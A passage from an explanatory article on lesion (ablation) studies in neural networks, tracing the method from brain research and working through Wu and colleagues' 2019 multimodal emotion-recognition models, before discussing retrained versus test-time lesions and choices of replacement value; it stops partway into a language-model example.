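# Lesion studies of multimodal neural networks: removing transformers, recurrent decoders and fusion modules to find what each contributes

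## What a lesion study is and which parts of a network it removes

To find out what one part of a system contributes, a researcher doing a lesion study removes or disables it, runs the system again, and measures how much worse the system performs. In machine learning, this is more often called an ablation study. Such studies are useful because a neural network may combine several mechanisms, each included for a plausible reason, and its final score does not show which of them improved performance.

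The problem is worse in multimodal networks, because they tend to have more kinds of part. A modality is one type of input, such as video, sound or text, and a multimodal network takes in several at once. It needs a way to relate moments in time to one another and a way to combine the modalities. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Attending to Emotional Narratives*, built networks of this kind to track the feelings of people telling stories from their lives on camera. They then built "lesioned models", each with one mechanism missing, to see which mechanisms mattered.

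### From brain lesions to programs

The method comes from brain research, where ablation has been used for over two hundred years, according to Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*. An early use was to test a theory of the physician Franz Gall, who proposed in the late eighteenth century that language and each personality trait have their own region of the cerebrum, and that the bumps on a skull reveal them. The church and the conservative establishment disliked the theory's materialism, and according to Parker (2018), in *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience*, their opposition prompted the French anatomist Pierre Flourens to examine the cortex.

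Flourens removed parts of animals' brains and watched what the animals could no longer do. Without a cerebellum they lost coordination and balance, and without a cerebrum they lost motor function and judgment. But his instruments were too crude for precise cuts, and his smaller lesions produced no specific deficits. According to Verma and Kumar (2022) in *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?*, he concluded that cognitive functions are spread over the whole cerebrum. *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum* records Gall's objection that no one could remove one part of a brain without affecting its neighbours. The same objection applies to artificial networks with little change.

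Evidence for localisation, the idea that particular functions depend on particular brain regions, came from patients. One of Paul Broca's patients, nicknamed Tan, understood speech and could gesture in reply, but his only spontaneous word was "tan". After Tan died, Broca found a lesion in his left frontal lobe and attributed the loss of speech to it. In the twentieth century, Brenda Milner and colleagues studied the patient H.M., who could barely form new memories after surgeons removed tissue from his medial temporal lobes, mainly the hippocampus. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* presents his case as the model of lesion reasoning, in which researchers infer a region's function from the dysfunction that follows damage to it. However, W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* recounts experiments in which Karl Lashley trained rats on a maze and another simple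 task while Shepherd Franz performed the ablations. In 1917 they reported little evidence for localisation.

Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, brought the word ablation into the field in a 1975 tutorial on speech understanding systems. Engineers had designed every component of these systems but still could not say how much each one added to overall performance. They could find out by removing a component and running the system again. Newell cautioned that this works only if the system degrades gracefully, meaning that it keeps working, but less well, when a part is missing. If a program crashes without its dictionary, the crash shows that the program needs a dictionary to run, but not how much a good dictionary helps.

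Many early programs failed Newell's condition, so researchers replaced a sophisticated component with a simpler one, for instance a selective search with an exhaustive one. In 2019, Wu and colleagues likewise replaced a recurrent layer with a simple linear layer, because without some output layer the network would have produced no ratings to score.

By the 1980s the practice had spread to learning systems. Langley (1988), in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*, recommended using "lesions" to study programs with several independent components. The researcher runs the system with and without a component and measures the difference. A footnote traced the idea to neuroscience. Langley added that a component that does not help learning can safely be removed.

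### One clip through a multimodal network

The video clips that Wu and colleagues used last two minutes and fifteen seconds on average. If someone describes a romantic breakup in a clip of that length, the network has to estimate how positive or negative the speaker feels in each second, producing 135 ratings. The simpler of the study's two full models, the Simple Fusion Transformer, does this in the following steps.

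The researchers first converted the raw input from each modality into features, which are lists of numbers that describe it. For the face, they took a video frame every tenth of a second, cropped it to the face, and ran it through an existing image-recognition network, which returned 1,000 numbers per frame. For the voice, standard software computed 88 acoustic measures every second. For the words, professional transcribers wrote out the speech, an alignment program gave each word a time, and a published table of word vectors supplied 300 numbers per word.

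The face, voice and word streams run at different rates, so the multimodal network cuts them into windows of one second for face and voice and five seconds for words. A small convolutional network, which applies the same filters to each pair of successive samples, condenses each window into one vector, with 256 numbers for the face, 256 for the voice and 300 for the words. The multimodal network repeats each word vector five times so that the text lines up with the other two streams.

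The next step is fusion, which combines the modalities. This model does little more than place the three vectors end to end, giving one vector of 812 numbers for each second of the clip.

The 135 fused vectors then enter a transformer encoder, a stack of layers built around self-attention. Self-attention lets the network revise its description of one window in the light of all the others. From each window's vector the layer computes three new ones, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying it with three matrices of learned weights. If the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the windows, the operation is

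$$\text{Attention}(X) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^{T}$ compares every window's query with every window's key, and division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps those products small. The softmax turns each window's row of comparisons into positive weights that sum to one. The window's new vector is the average of all the values under those weights. If the speaker mentions a ring at second 12 and explains at second 90 that it went back to the shop, the network can learn to give second 90 a large weight when it rewrites second 12. Wu and colleagues ran eight such operations in parallel in each layer, followed them with a small feed-forward network, and stacked six of these blocks.

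The last part is a recurrent decoder. A recurrent layer works through the windows in order and carries a state forward from each to the next. The type in this model is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which keeps a memory $c_t$ and updates it at every window:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The layer computes $g_t$, the proposed new content, from the current window and its own previous output $h_{t-1}$. It computes the three gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ from the same two things. The gates take values between 0 and 1, and they set how much of the old memory to keep, how much new content to write, and how much of the memory to show. A final linear step turns $h_t$ into the rating for that second:

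$$\hat{r}_t = W h_t + b$$

Attention and recurrence both move information across time, but a network may need both because they move different information. Self-attention lets each window draw on any other in one step, including later ones. The LSTM runs only forward, so it cannot use second 90 when it processes second 12, and information from second 12 must survive 78 updates before it can affect second 90.

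The LSTM adds sensitivity to the order of the windows. The attention formula has no term for a window's position, so shuffling the windows reorders the output vectors without changing them. Designers of transformers therefore usually add a code for position to the input. Wu and colleagues' equations for their encoder include no such code, and if the network had none either, the order of the windows could influence the ratings only through the LSTM. The LSTM also lets a mood persist, since each rating depends on a memory that changes gradually.

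Neither mechanism is well suited to weighing one modality against another. The simple model's attention weights apply to whole windows, so the encoder can use them to favour second 90 over second 12, but not to favour the voice over the face within second 90. Weighing modalities matters when they conflict, as when a speaker smiles while describing a funeral. A dedicated fusion module does this, and the study's second full model, the Memory Fusion Transformer, has one.

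In that model each modality has its own transformer encoder, whose outputs go to a Memory Fusion Network with one LSTM per modality. At each second the network lines up the memories of all three LSTMs, for the current window and the one before, and a small network assigns a weight to every entry, so a change in the voice can count for more when the face has not changed. The weighted result updates a shared multimodal memory through gates much like those of an LSTM. A linear layer then predicts the rating from the shared memory and the three LSTM outputs. Because the fusion module contains its own recurrence, a researcher who removes the whole module removes both fusion and recurrence, which is the kind of problem Gall complained about.

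### The size of the drop

The basic measure in a lesion study is a subtraction:

$$\Delta = S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{lesioned}}$$

$S_{\text{full}}$ is the score of the full model, the network with all its components, and $S_{\text{lesioned}}$ is the score of the lesioned variant on the same test examples. A positive $\Delta$ means that the network did worse without the component. (Where a low score is good, as with error rates, the sign flips.)

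Wu and colleagues scored their models by the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which measures how closely predicted ratings match human ones and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Given only the words of the test clips, the Simple Fusion Transformer averaged .34. Removing its transformer encoder lowered the average to .21. Keeping the encoder but replacing the LSTM with a linear layer lowered it from .34 to .03.

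A lesion study can remove a component before or after training. In a retrained lesion, the researcher trains a new network from scratch without the component. In a test-time lesion, the researcher disables the component in a trained network and does not train the network further. Wu and colleagues used retrained lesions, and most ablations reported in machine-learning papers are also retrained. Lillian and colleagues complained that such work resembles a search for good settings more than surgery, since a neuroscientist damages a brain that has already learned.

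Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) took the surgical approach in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, reaching 94.6% accuracy on 10,000 test images, and then disabled its units one at a time by setting each unit's incoming weights to zero. In the first hidden layer, which had only 20 units, disabling one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while disabling another lowered it by 1.4.

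Silencing a third unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but made the network 5.7 points better at recognising fives. A component can help with most of a task and hurt performance on the rest, which the overall drop alone does not show because $\Delta$ is an average over the examples in the test set.

Researchers running a lesion study need to determine, in this order, whether removing a component lowers the network's score, whether the drop is larger than chance would produce, and what it implies about the component. Subtracting the lesioned network's score from the intact network's score shows only whether the scores differ.

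In 1988, Langley expected that machine learning could usually do without repeated observations and significance tests, because the researcher controls the algorithm completely and, with artificial data, the environment too. This expectation does not fit neural networks well. Their training starts from random weights and usually takes the data in random order, so two runs of the same design can end with different scores. The test examples are also a sample. Wu and colleagues had 39 test clips, and their full model's average score of .34 had a standard deviation of .33 across clips, so a gap of .13 between two averages needs a significance test before anyone relies on it.

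When Wu and colleagues removed the LSTM from their model, its score fell by .31, and they concluded that recurrent connections are essential for carrying information from one window to the next. The drop is consistent with that conclusion, but it could also have occurred because the network trained badly without the LSTM. The score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

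## A complete example: lesioned models of emotion in spoken stories

The text-only scores used as evidence for recurrence are one row of a larger table. Wu and colleagues tested two full models and three lesioned variants on up to seven combinations of face, voice and words, and the effect of a lesion varied with the combination. Later networks have far exceeded the best scores from this 2019 work, but the study is small enough to follow from the raw ratings to the conclusions.

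### Stories, speakers and ratings

The clips come from the Stanford Emotional Narratives Dataset (SEND), which contains seven and a quarter hours of video. In its 193 clips, 49 people tell unscripted stories about events such as winning a prize, going on holiday or losing someone they loved. Wu and colleagues trained their networks on 114 clips from 29 speakers, checked them during development on a validation set of 40 clips from 10 other speakers, and ran the final test on 39 clips from the remaining 10. No speaker appears in more than one set, so a network could not raise its test score by learning how a particular person looks when upset.

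The networks had to predict valence, which is how positive or negative an emotion is. About 20 observers watched each clip and moved a slider between "very negative" (−1) and "very positive" (1) to show how they thought the speaker felt at that moment, with one reading every half second. Observers disagree, so the researchers combined their ratings in a weighted average that counts an observer for less if he or she is out of step with the rest:

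$$r_{\text{EWE}} = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, r_j}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \text{Corr}(r_j, \bar{r})$$

Here $r_j$ is the series of ratings from observer $j$, $\bar{r}$ is the unweighted average of all the observers' ratings, and the weight $w_j$ is the correlation between the two. EWE stands for evaluator weighted estimator. The networks therefore learned to predict what the observers thought the speaker felt, which may differ from what the speaker actually felt.

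### How the score measures agreement

The study's measure of success, the concordance correlation coefficient, compares two series $X$ and $Y$, such as the predicted and the observed ratings of one clip:

$$\text{CCC}(X,Y) = \frac{2\rho\,\sigma_X\sigma_Y}{(\mu_X - \mu_Y)^2 + \sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Y^2}$$

The symbol $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations of the two series. Predictions that rise and fall exactly with the ratings have a Pearson correlation of 1, even if they are all too high or move only half as far as they should. The CCC penalises both errors. Suppose a network's predictions follow the observed ratings of a clip perfectly, but the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the predictions have one of 0.15. The CCC is then 0.09/0.1125, or .80. If the predictions are also 0.3 too high on average, it falls to 0.09/0.2025,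 or .44.

A network that gives the same rating for every second of a clip scores 0, even if that rating is the clip's mean rating. A score near 0 can therefore come from predictions that barely change or from predictions that change at the wrong times. A negative score means the predictions tend to fall when the ratings rise.

Wu and colleagues computed the CCC for each clip and averaged the results. They measured human performance the same way, comparing each observer's ratings with the weighted average of the other observers' ratings. On the test clips, people averaged .50, with a standard deviation of .12 across clips. This score shows how well a typical individual matches the group, so a network trained on group averages could beat it and still judge emotions no better than the group does.

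### The two full models and the Memory Fusion Network

The two full models apply attention and fusion in opposite orders. The Simple Fusion Transformer (SFT) combines the modalities before its transformer encoder, while the Memory Fusion Transformer (MFT) combines them afterwards in its Memory Fusion Network, so its voice encoder receives no facial data.

*Memory Fusion Network for Multi-view Sequential Learning* (Zadeh, Poria and colleagues, 2018) introduced this fusion module, designed for videos of people speaking to a camera, such as product reviews. The original version processed the whole sequence before making one prediction from its final state. Wu and colleagues adapted it to give a rating at every window.

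The module begins with one LSTM per modality. For modality $m$ at window $t$,

$$h_{m,t},\, c_{m,t} = \text{LSTM}_m(h_{m,t-1},\, x_{m,t})$$

where $x_{m,t}$ is the vector from that modality's transformer encoder, $c_{m,t}$ is the LSTM's memory and $h_{m,t}$ is its output.

The delta-memory attention network then brings together the memories from the present and previous windows and weights them entry by entry:

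$$C_t = [\,c_{m,t-1},\, c_{m,t}\,]_{\text{all } m}, \qquad A_t = f_A(C_t), \qquad D_t = A_t \odot C_t$$

With all three modalities, $C_t$ has 1,624 entries, 812 for each of the two windows. The function $f_A$ is a small neural network that learns during training how much weight to give different combinations of entries.

The previous window keeps the network from counting one event many times. If a speaker's voice begins to shake at second 60 while the face stays composed, that combination may be informative. But the LSTM memories could hold the same combination for the next ten seconds, and a weighting network that received only the present memories would give it the same weight in each of those seconds. Zadeh and colleagues argued that such recurring patterns would dominate the weights. Given both windows, $f_A$ can assign high weights only to entries that are changing.

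The last component, the multi-view gated memory, stores what the modalities have jointly indicated so far. Three more small networks turn $D_t$ into a proposed update $\hat{u}_t$, a gate $\gamma_{1,t}$ for how much of the old memory to retain, and a gate $\gamma_{2,t}$ for how much of the update to add:

$$u_t = \gamma_{2,t} \odot \tanh(\hat{u}_t) + \gamma_{1,t} \odot u_{t-1}$$

The final linear layer receives the separate outputs $h_{m,t}$ as well as the shared memory $u_t$, so it can still use the words if the shared memory is useless.

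Zadeh and colleagues had already lesioned the module. One variant removed the attention and the shared memory, leaving three unconnected LSTMs. Accuracy at telling positive from negative opinions in one set of online videos fell from 77.4% to 76.5%, a difference of six of the 686 test segments. On a set of YouTube reviews with three classes, it fell from 61.0% to 47.5%, a much larger percentage drop but only eight of 59 segments. Another variant kept the module but hid the previous window from the attention network. They called the previous window's role crucial, and accuracy did fall in most of their comparisons. But when the task on the first dataset was to choose among seven grades of opinion, the lesioned variant did slightly better than the full model (34.5% against 34.1%).

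### Three lesioned variants

For their own study, Wu and colleagues built three lesioned variants.

B1-LSTM is the SFT without its transformer encoder. The joined vectors for each window go straight into the LSTM.

B2-Trans is the SFT with a linear layer in place of its LSTM, so no recurrent connection links one window to the next.

B3-MFN is the MFT without its three transformer encoders, so the Memory Fusion Network receives the condensed face, voice and word vectors directly.

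Each of the three lesioned models was retrained without the removed part, so its other layers could adapt. The scores of B1-LSTM therefore show how well this design can learn the task without a transformer, but not how heavily the trained SFT depended on its transformer.

The set also lacks a variant that keeps the MFT's transformers and removes only its fusion module. The nearest comparison is between the MFT and the SFT, but those two networks also differ in the number of encoders, the number of LSTMs and the order of the operations.

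### Scores and tests

These are the mean CCCs on the test clips, with standard deviations across clips in brackets. The MFT and B3-MFN have no scores for single modalities because there is nothing to fuse.

| Inputs | SFT | B1-LSTM | B2-Trans | MFT | B3-MFN | Human observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | .09 (.27) | .05 (.17) | .05 (.13) | – | – | – |
| Voice | .13 (.40) | .09 (.33) | .00 (.03) | – | – | – |
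| Words | .34 (.33) | .21 (.22) | .03 (.11) | – | – | – |
| Face + voice | .16 (.35) | .06 (.31) | .02 (.03) | .08 (.19) | .09 (.33) | – |
| Voice + words | .08 (.20) | .17 (.34) | .01 (.03) | .33 (.35) | .33 (.30) | – |
| Face + words | .35 (.31) | .17 (.21) | .05 (.10) | .36 (.28) | .31 (.30) | – |
| All three | .14 (.34) | −.02 (.18) | .00 (.06) | .44 (.31) | .28 (.30) | .50 (.12) |

(The published table has lost the minus sign from B1-LSTM's score with all three modalities. The slides that Wu and colleagues showed at a conference give it as −.02.)

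The researchers compared pairs of models with paired *t*-tests. A paired *t*-test calculates the difference between the two models' scores on each clip, then compares the average difference with how much the differences vary. The *p*-value is the probability of an average difference at least as large as the one observed if the models did not really differ. The number in brackets after *t* is one less than the number of differences. A test on one combination of inputs has 39 differences, one per clip. A test on all seven combinations has 273, so each clip counts seven times.

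| Comparison | Inputs | Mean difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT minus B1-LSTM | all seven combinations | .08 | *t*(272) = 3.43, *p* < .001 |
| SFT minus B1-LSTM | words | .13 | *t*(38) = 2.30, *p* = .03 |
| SFT minus B2-Trans | all seven combinations | .16 | *t*(272) = 7.98, *p* < .001 |
| B1-LSTM minus B2-Trans | all seven combinations | .08 | *t*(272) = 5.03, *p* < .001 |
| MFT minus SFT | the four with two or three modalities | .12 | *t*(155) = 3.66, *p* < .001 |
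| MFT minus B3-MFN | the same four | .05 | *t*(155) = 2.07, *p* = .04 |
| MFT minus B3-MFN | all three modalities | .16 | *t*(38) = 2.83, *p* = .007 |
| Human minus MFT | all three modalities | .06 | *t*(38) = 1.28, *p* = .21 |

Wu and colleagues concluded from the B1-LSTM results that the transformer is "essential for encoding emotional information", especially between different windows of a video. They judged the LSTM's recurrent connections essential too, because B2-Trans did so badly. They credited the SFT's success to the combination of the two, and added that this success was limited to the words. They also wrote that the Memory Fusion Network alone "can capture multimodal information well on this task", with some improvement from the transformers, citing the lack of a significant difference between B3-MFN and the SFT with its best pair of modalities (*p* = .26). They described the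 MFT's score of .44 with all three modalities as not significantly different from the human score, but this does not show that the two are equal. The MFT's scores also varied much more across clips than people's did, with a standard deviation of .31 against .12.

The researchers wrote that it was still unclear under what theoretical conditions attention helps. As an informal check, they ran the text-only SFT on Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech and picked out the moments where the predicted valence changed most. Those passages seemed emotionally charged to them, but they had no human ratings of the speech to compare with the predictions.

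### Where the scores vary more than the conclusions

Wu and colleagues wrote that removing the transformer from the SFT made performance significantly worse "on all modalities", but their test pooled all seven combinations of modalities. With voice and words together, the lesioned variant did better, scoring .17 to the full SFT's .08. The validation clips gave the same two scores. On those clips, B1-LSTM also matched the SFT on all three modalities together, at .12, and scored slightly higher on face and voice, .16 to .15. So the transformer helped the SFT with words alone and with face and words, but its benefit with other combinations is doubtful.

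Adding the voice seems to have hurt the SFT. Its test score fell from .34 to .08 when the voice was added to the words, and from .35 to .14 when it was added to the face and words. The researchers blamed simple fusion, arguing that concatenating vectors does not combine the modalities adequately. Simple fusion may be part of the cause, but B1-LSTM also concatenates its vectors, and its score fell by only .04 when the voice was added to the words. The SFT's larger drops came either from using simple fusion with the transformer or from a training run that went badly.

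The comparison of the two full models is similar. According to the paper, the MFT significantly outperformed the SFT on every combination of two or three modalities, but with face and voice the MFT scored .08 and the SFT .16. With face and words they were almost equal, at .36 and .35. Nearly all of the MFT's advantage came from the two combinations on which the SFT's score had dropped sharply, voice with words (.33 against .08) and all three modalities (.44 against .14).

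Wu and colleagues acknowledged that removing the transformers from the MFT mattered mainly when the model used all three modalities, where the score fell from .44 to .28. The score stayed at .33 with voice and words, fell by .05 with face and words, and rose by .01 with face and voice. On the validation clips, removing the transformers raised the score for face and voice from .06 to .22.

B2-Trans scored .05 or less in every condition. Its standard deviations were only .03 with the voice alone or with pairs that include the voice, so it did about equally badly on nearly every clip. Predictions that barely changed would produce this pattern, so the network may not have learned the task at all.

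### Later scores on the same stories

In *Reading between the lines*, Oded, Rubin and colleagues found that the general-purpose language models GPT-4, Claude and Gemini matched or exceeded human accuracy at judging emotion from transcripts of recorded autobiographical stories like these. Specialised networks had outperformed the average observer on SEND itself by 2020.

The first of them, *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis* (Wu, Nguyen and Ong, 2020), kept both a transformer and an LSTM but used them differently. It applied self-attention to the words within each five-second window and used the LSTM to connect the windows, whereas the SFT had applied attention across the whole story. With words alone, the new network scored .54 on the same 39 test clips, where the SFT had scored .34.

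*Affect2MM* (2021) reported .60, both with voice and words and with all three modalities. Its network encodes the inputs with LSTMs and uses attention between pairs of modalities. The results are only loosely comparable with those from 2019. The stated split of 144, 39 and 41 videos adds up to 224, but the dataset has only 193, so the test clips may differ. The network also scored .58 from face and voice without words, whereas no network in Wu and colleagues' study passed .16 on the test clips with those inputs. This is possibly because its decoder also takes past emotion values as an input, which would make the task easier if those values were the observers' ratings and not the network's own earlier predictions.

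The highest score, .65, came from a network that used only the words and had no transformer encoder of its own. In *Attention Uncovers Task-Relevant Semantics in Emotional Narrative Understanding*, Nguyen, Wu and Ong (2021) used one LSTM to read the words within a window and a second to read the windows in order. A simple attention layer between them averaged the first LSTM's outputs using learned weights. With GloVe word vectors, as in the 2019 study, this network averaged .58 over 20 training runs. With word vectors from BERT, a language model that is itself a transformer, it reached .65, significantly above the human score of .50 (*t* = 3.81, *p* < .001). Across different word vectors, the same architecture scored between .38 and .65, a wider range than most of the gaps between full and lesioned models in the 2019 study.

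Nguyen and colleagues also made lesioned versions, again averaging over 20 runs. Removing the attention layer lowered the score from .58 to .45 with five-second windows. The score fell by only .05 with three-second windows and by .11 with ten-second windows, so the benefit of attention depended on window length.

Their simplest version, a single LSTM that read the story word by word with no attention and no windows, averaged .43. An earlier published network with two LSTM layers and a small attention layer between them had reached .40. With words alone, both did better than the SFT (.34) and far better than B1-LSTM (.21). The networks differ in more than one respect, but recurrent networks without a transformer could clearly do much better on these clips than B1-LSTM did. Had the SFT been compared with a stronger variant of that kind, its transformer would have appeared to contribute much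 less, or nothing.

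## Choosing the lesion and its controls

Because the choice of comparison can change the result this much, researchers need to decide what to compare before they train or disable anything. It helps to first write down the claim the study is meant to support.

### Two claims and two lesions

To test whether networks of this type learn the task better with the component, researchers need a retrained lesion, which gives the network a chance to learn without it. They need a test-time lesion to test whether one particular trained network relies on the component to produce its answers, because retraining would produce a different network.

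The two lesions can give different answers. Suppose that a network makes one estimate of valence from the voice, $v$, and another from the words, $w$, and that each estimate happens to equal the correct rating $r$ at every second. Training might settle on an even split:

$$\hat{r} = \tfrac{1}{2}v + \tfrac{1}{2}w$$

The full model then has a CCC of 1. If the researcher sets $v$ to zero in the trained network (a test-time lesion), its predictions halve and the CCC falls to .80, assuming that the ratings average zero. If the researcher instead trains a new network without the voice (a retrained lesion), it can learn to give the words a weight of 1 and score 1 again. Both results are correct, because the trained network relied on the voice but a network of the same design can perform as well without it.

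The results can also disagree in the opposite direction. A component may help a network find a rough solution early in training, then fall out of use as other parts improve. Disabling it after training would not reduce performance, but a network trained without it might never perform as well.

In real networks the two methods can differ by roughly a factor of ten, as *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) reports for networks that label each step of a sequence. The cause was a form of normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values by their mean and spread. If a layer computes these over the whole sequence, each time step slightly affects all the others, which gives the network an extra path for context. Ablating a component of the trained network also removed this path, so the measured drop included the loss of both.

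The same paper cites two older warnings, both from 2019. Hooker and colleagues found that methods for identifying important input features ranked differently once the researchers retrained the networks without those features. Liu and colleagues found that a pruned architecture trained from scratch can match a network pruned after training and then fine-tuned.

The choice also depends on the available compute. A test-time lesion needs only another pass over the test examples, so a researcher can try hundreds. A retrained lesion needs at least one full training run per variant, which may be impractical for a large language model. A researcher who can run only the test-time lesion should make only the narrower claim.

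### What to put in the component's place

When a researcher disables a component in a trained network, the later layers still require an input in place of its output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write $\mathcal{A}(x)$ for the component's output on input $x$, and $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(x, a)$ for the network's output when $a$ replaces $\mathcal{A}(x)$. The common replacement methods differ only in their choice of $a$.

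A toy network shows how much the choice matters. One component outputs 6 in happy windows and 4 in sad windows, and the two kinds of window are equally common. The next layer subtracts 5, so the network's answer is +1 for happy and −1 for sad. The last column of the table gives the damage, the average squared difference between the lesioned and intact networks' answers.

| Replacement | Lesioned network | What it assumes | Damage |
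|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(x, 0)$ | Later layers treat zero as the absence of a signal | 26 |
| Dataset mean | $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(x, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{A}(X')])$ | The average output is neutral | 1 |
| Output from another input $X'$ | $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(x, \mathcal{A}(X'))$ | A realistic but wrong value does little extra harm | 2 |
| Identity, where $h(x)$ is the layer's input | $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(x, h(x))$ | The next layer can use the previous layer's output | depends on $h$ |
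| Learned constant | $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(x, a^*)$ | The researcher can find the least harmful constant | 1 |

The toy component never outputs zero, so setting its output to zero gives the next layer an unfamiliar value, which it turns into an answer of −5. Of the 26 units of damage, 25 come from that unfamiliar value and only 1 comes from the missing information. Zero is safer in networks that add the component's output to a running total, as transformers do, because adding zero leaves the total unchanged. Even in these networks, later layers may depend on a constant amount that the component usually adds.

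Replacing a component's output with its mean over the dataset preserves the constant amount the component contributes and removes only the variation around it. But the mean can be a value that the component never produces. Suppose a component outputs +1 and −1 equally often and the next layer squares the result. The square is always 1, so the component passes no information to the rest of the network. Replacing its output with the mean, 0, makes the square 0, which would change the network's answer even though no useful information was lost.

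Outputs taken from another input are always values that the component really produces, but they may conflict with the rest of the network. For example, the voice may come from a story about winning a prize and the words from a story about a funeral. The drop in performance then reflects this conflict as well as the loss of the right voice. It also depends on which other input the researcher draws, so the result should be an average over many draws.

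Researchers can reduce the conflict by choosing a closely matched input. A standard test sentence for language models begins "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", and the model should continue with "John". Researchers change the names, run the new sentence through the model, and copy the component's output back into the original run. Li and Janson call this a counterfactual ablation. Because most of the sentence stays the same, the copied output may still carry useful information about the original. The method is also hard to apply to emotional stories, since few video clips can be matched with another that differs only in the feeling in the speaker's voice.

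An identity replacement skips a layer and passes its input straight to the next one, so the layer's input and output must have the same length. Skipping the whole encoder in the trained Simple Fusion Transformer (SFT) would give its LSTM the same fused vectors that the LSTM in B1-LSTM receives. The two networks would then have the same structure, but the SFT's LSTM learned to work with the encoder's output and might perform badly on anything else.

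Li and Janson's own proposal, optimal ablation, is to search for the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X,a),\, \mathcal{M}(X)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}(X)$ is the intact network's answer and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the lesioned network's answer is from it. They argue that no replacement that ignores the current input can do less damage than $a^*$. Such a replacement is either a constant, such as zero or the mean, or a random choice among constants, such as the component's output on an unrelated input. The expected damage from a random choice is the average of the damage from each constant, so it cannot be lower than the damage from the least damaging constant, $a^*$.

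Any damage beyond that minimum comes from what Li and Janson call spoofing, in which the replacement gives later layers false or inconsistent information. They distinguish it from deletion, the loss of the information the component carried about the input. They lesioned each attention head and feed-forward block of the language model GPT-2 small in several ways, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the median component, replacing its output with the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 17.7% as much as using its output from another input, and 33.0% as much as using its mean output. Most of the damage that the usual methods measured therefore came from the replacement values.

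The choice of replacement value also changes which components look important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation. The rank correlation was .907 for the optimal constant, about .83 for the mean and for values from other inputs, and .590 for zero.

No formula gives $a^*$, so researchers find it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace mechanisms inside language models, starts from the component's mean output and adjusts it for up to 1,000 steps on training examples. It measures the loss on separate validation examples every 50 steps and stops early if that loss has not improved for 150 steps. Its search minimises the loss on the task, whereas Li and Janson's formula minimises the distance from the intact network's answers. Their formula would therefore count a constant that improves on the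 intact network as damage, because it changes the answers, while the benchmark would count it as a success.

Even the best constant may give later layers somewhat misleading input, as Li and Janson acknowledge. The choice of test examples matters too. If a component detects that a text is in English and every test sentence is English, its output may hardly vary, and both the mean and the optimal constant will reproduce it. The lesion will then show no damage, even if the network would fail without that signal. Researchers should therefore use examples on which the component's output ought to vary, and try more than one replacement. The rest of the network may also compensate for the lesion, which makes the component look less important than it was.

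### Deleting a part or replacing it before training

In a retrained lesion, the other layers learn to work without the component, so they don't receive values unlike those in training. But deleting a component usually removes more than the function being studied.

For example, Wu and colleagues took B1-LSTM's low scores as evidence about the exchange of information between windows, but deleting the encoder also removed six feed-forward networks that transform each window separately. When words are the only input, the sizes stated in the paper imply about two million weights in the attention matrices, so B1-LSTM was also a much smaller network. A more precise lesion would replace each attention layer with a layer of similar size that processes each window separately. The network would keep its depth and most of its capacity, and lose only the exchange between windows.

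A similar option exists for the LSTM. B2-Trans replaced it with a linear layer, which removed the gates and the nonlinear functions along with the memory. Wu and colleagues could have kept the LSTM and reset its memory and previous output to zero at every window. The memory update would then lose its first term and become

$$c_t = i_t \odot g_t$$

and the layer could still transform the current window but carry nothing forward.

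After choosing the replacement, researchers need to decide what to hold equal between the full model and the lesioned variant. The usual candidates are parameter count, computation, training steps and tuning effort.

A variant with fewer parameters may do worse simply because it is smaller, and widening its remaining layers can correct for this. But on a dataset as small as SEND, with 114 training clips, a larger network may do worse because it memorises the clips. It is therefore hard to guess whether a difference in size favours the full model or the variant.

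Training each variant for the same number of steps gives them all the same amount of data, but one may have stopped improving while another is still learning. Curves of validation score against training step show whether this has happened. The variants may also use different amounts of computation, because one step can take far longer in one architecture than in another.

Unequal tuning is easy to overlook and can exaggerate a lesion's effect. If a researcher tries thirty learning rates for the full model and reuses the best one for the lesioned variant, part of the drop in performance will come from using a rate chosen for a different network. Giving each variant the same number of trials over the same range, and selecting the best setting for each on the validation set, is fairer. Wu and colleagues' paper gives neither parameter counts nor tuning effort for the lesioned variants, so neither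 can be ruled out as a cause of the differences.

No study can hold all of these equal at once. A recurrent layer and an attention layer with the same number of parameters generally need different amounts of computation. The researcher has to choose the quantity that matters for the claim, hold it equal, and report the others.

### A language model with and without attention

*An Exploratory Ablation of a Small MLA–SSM Hybrid Language Model* (Koutsiaris, 2026) reports enough of these quantities to show how they affect the conclusions. The full model has 12 layers, each with attention and a recurrent branch side by side. The attention compresses its keys and values to save memory. The recurrent branch updates a fixed-size state at each token, and a learned gate combines the two outputs. The feed-forward part contains eight small "expert" networks, and a router chooses two of them for each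 token.

Koutsiaris trained five variants from scratch, once each, for 4,000 steps on the same amount of web text. The score is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better. Active parameters are the weights the network uses for each token.

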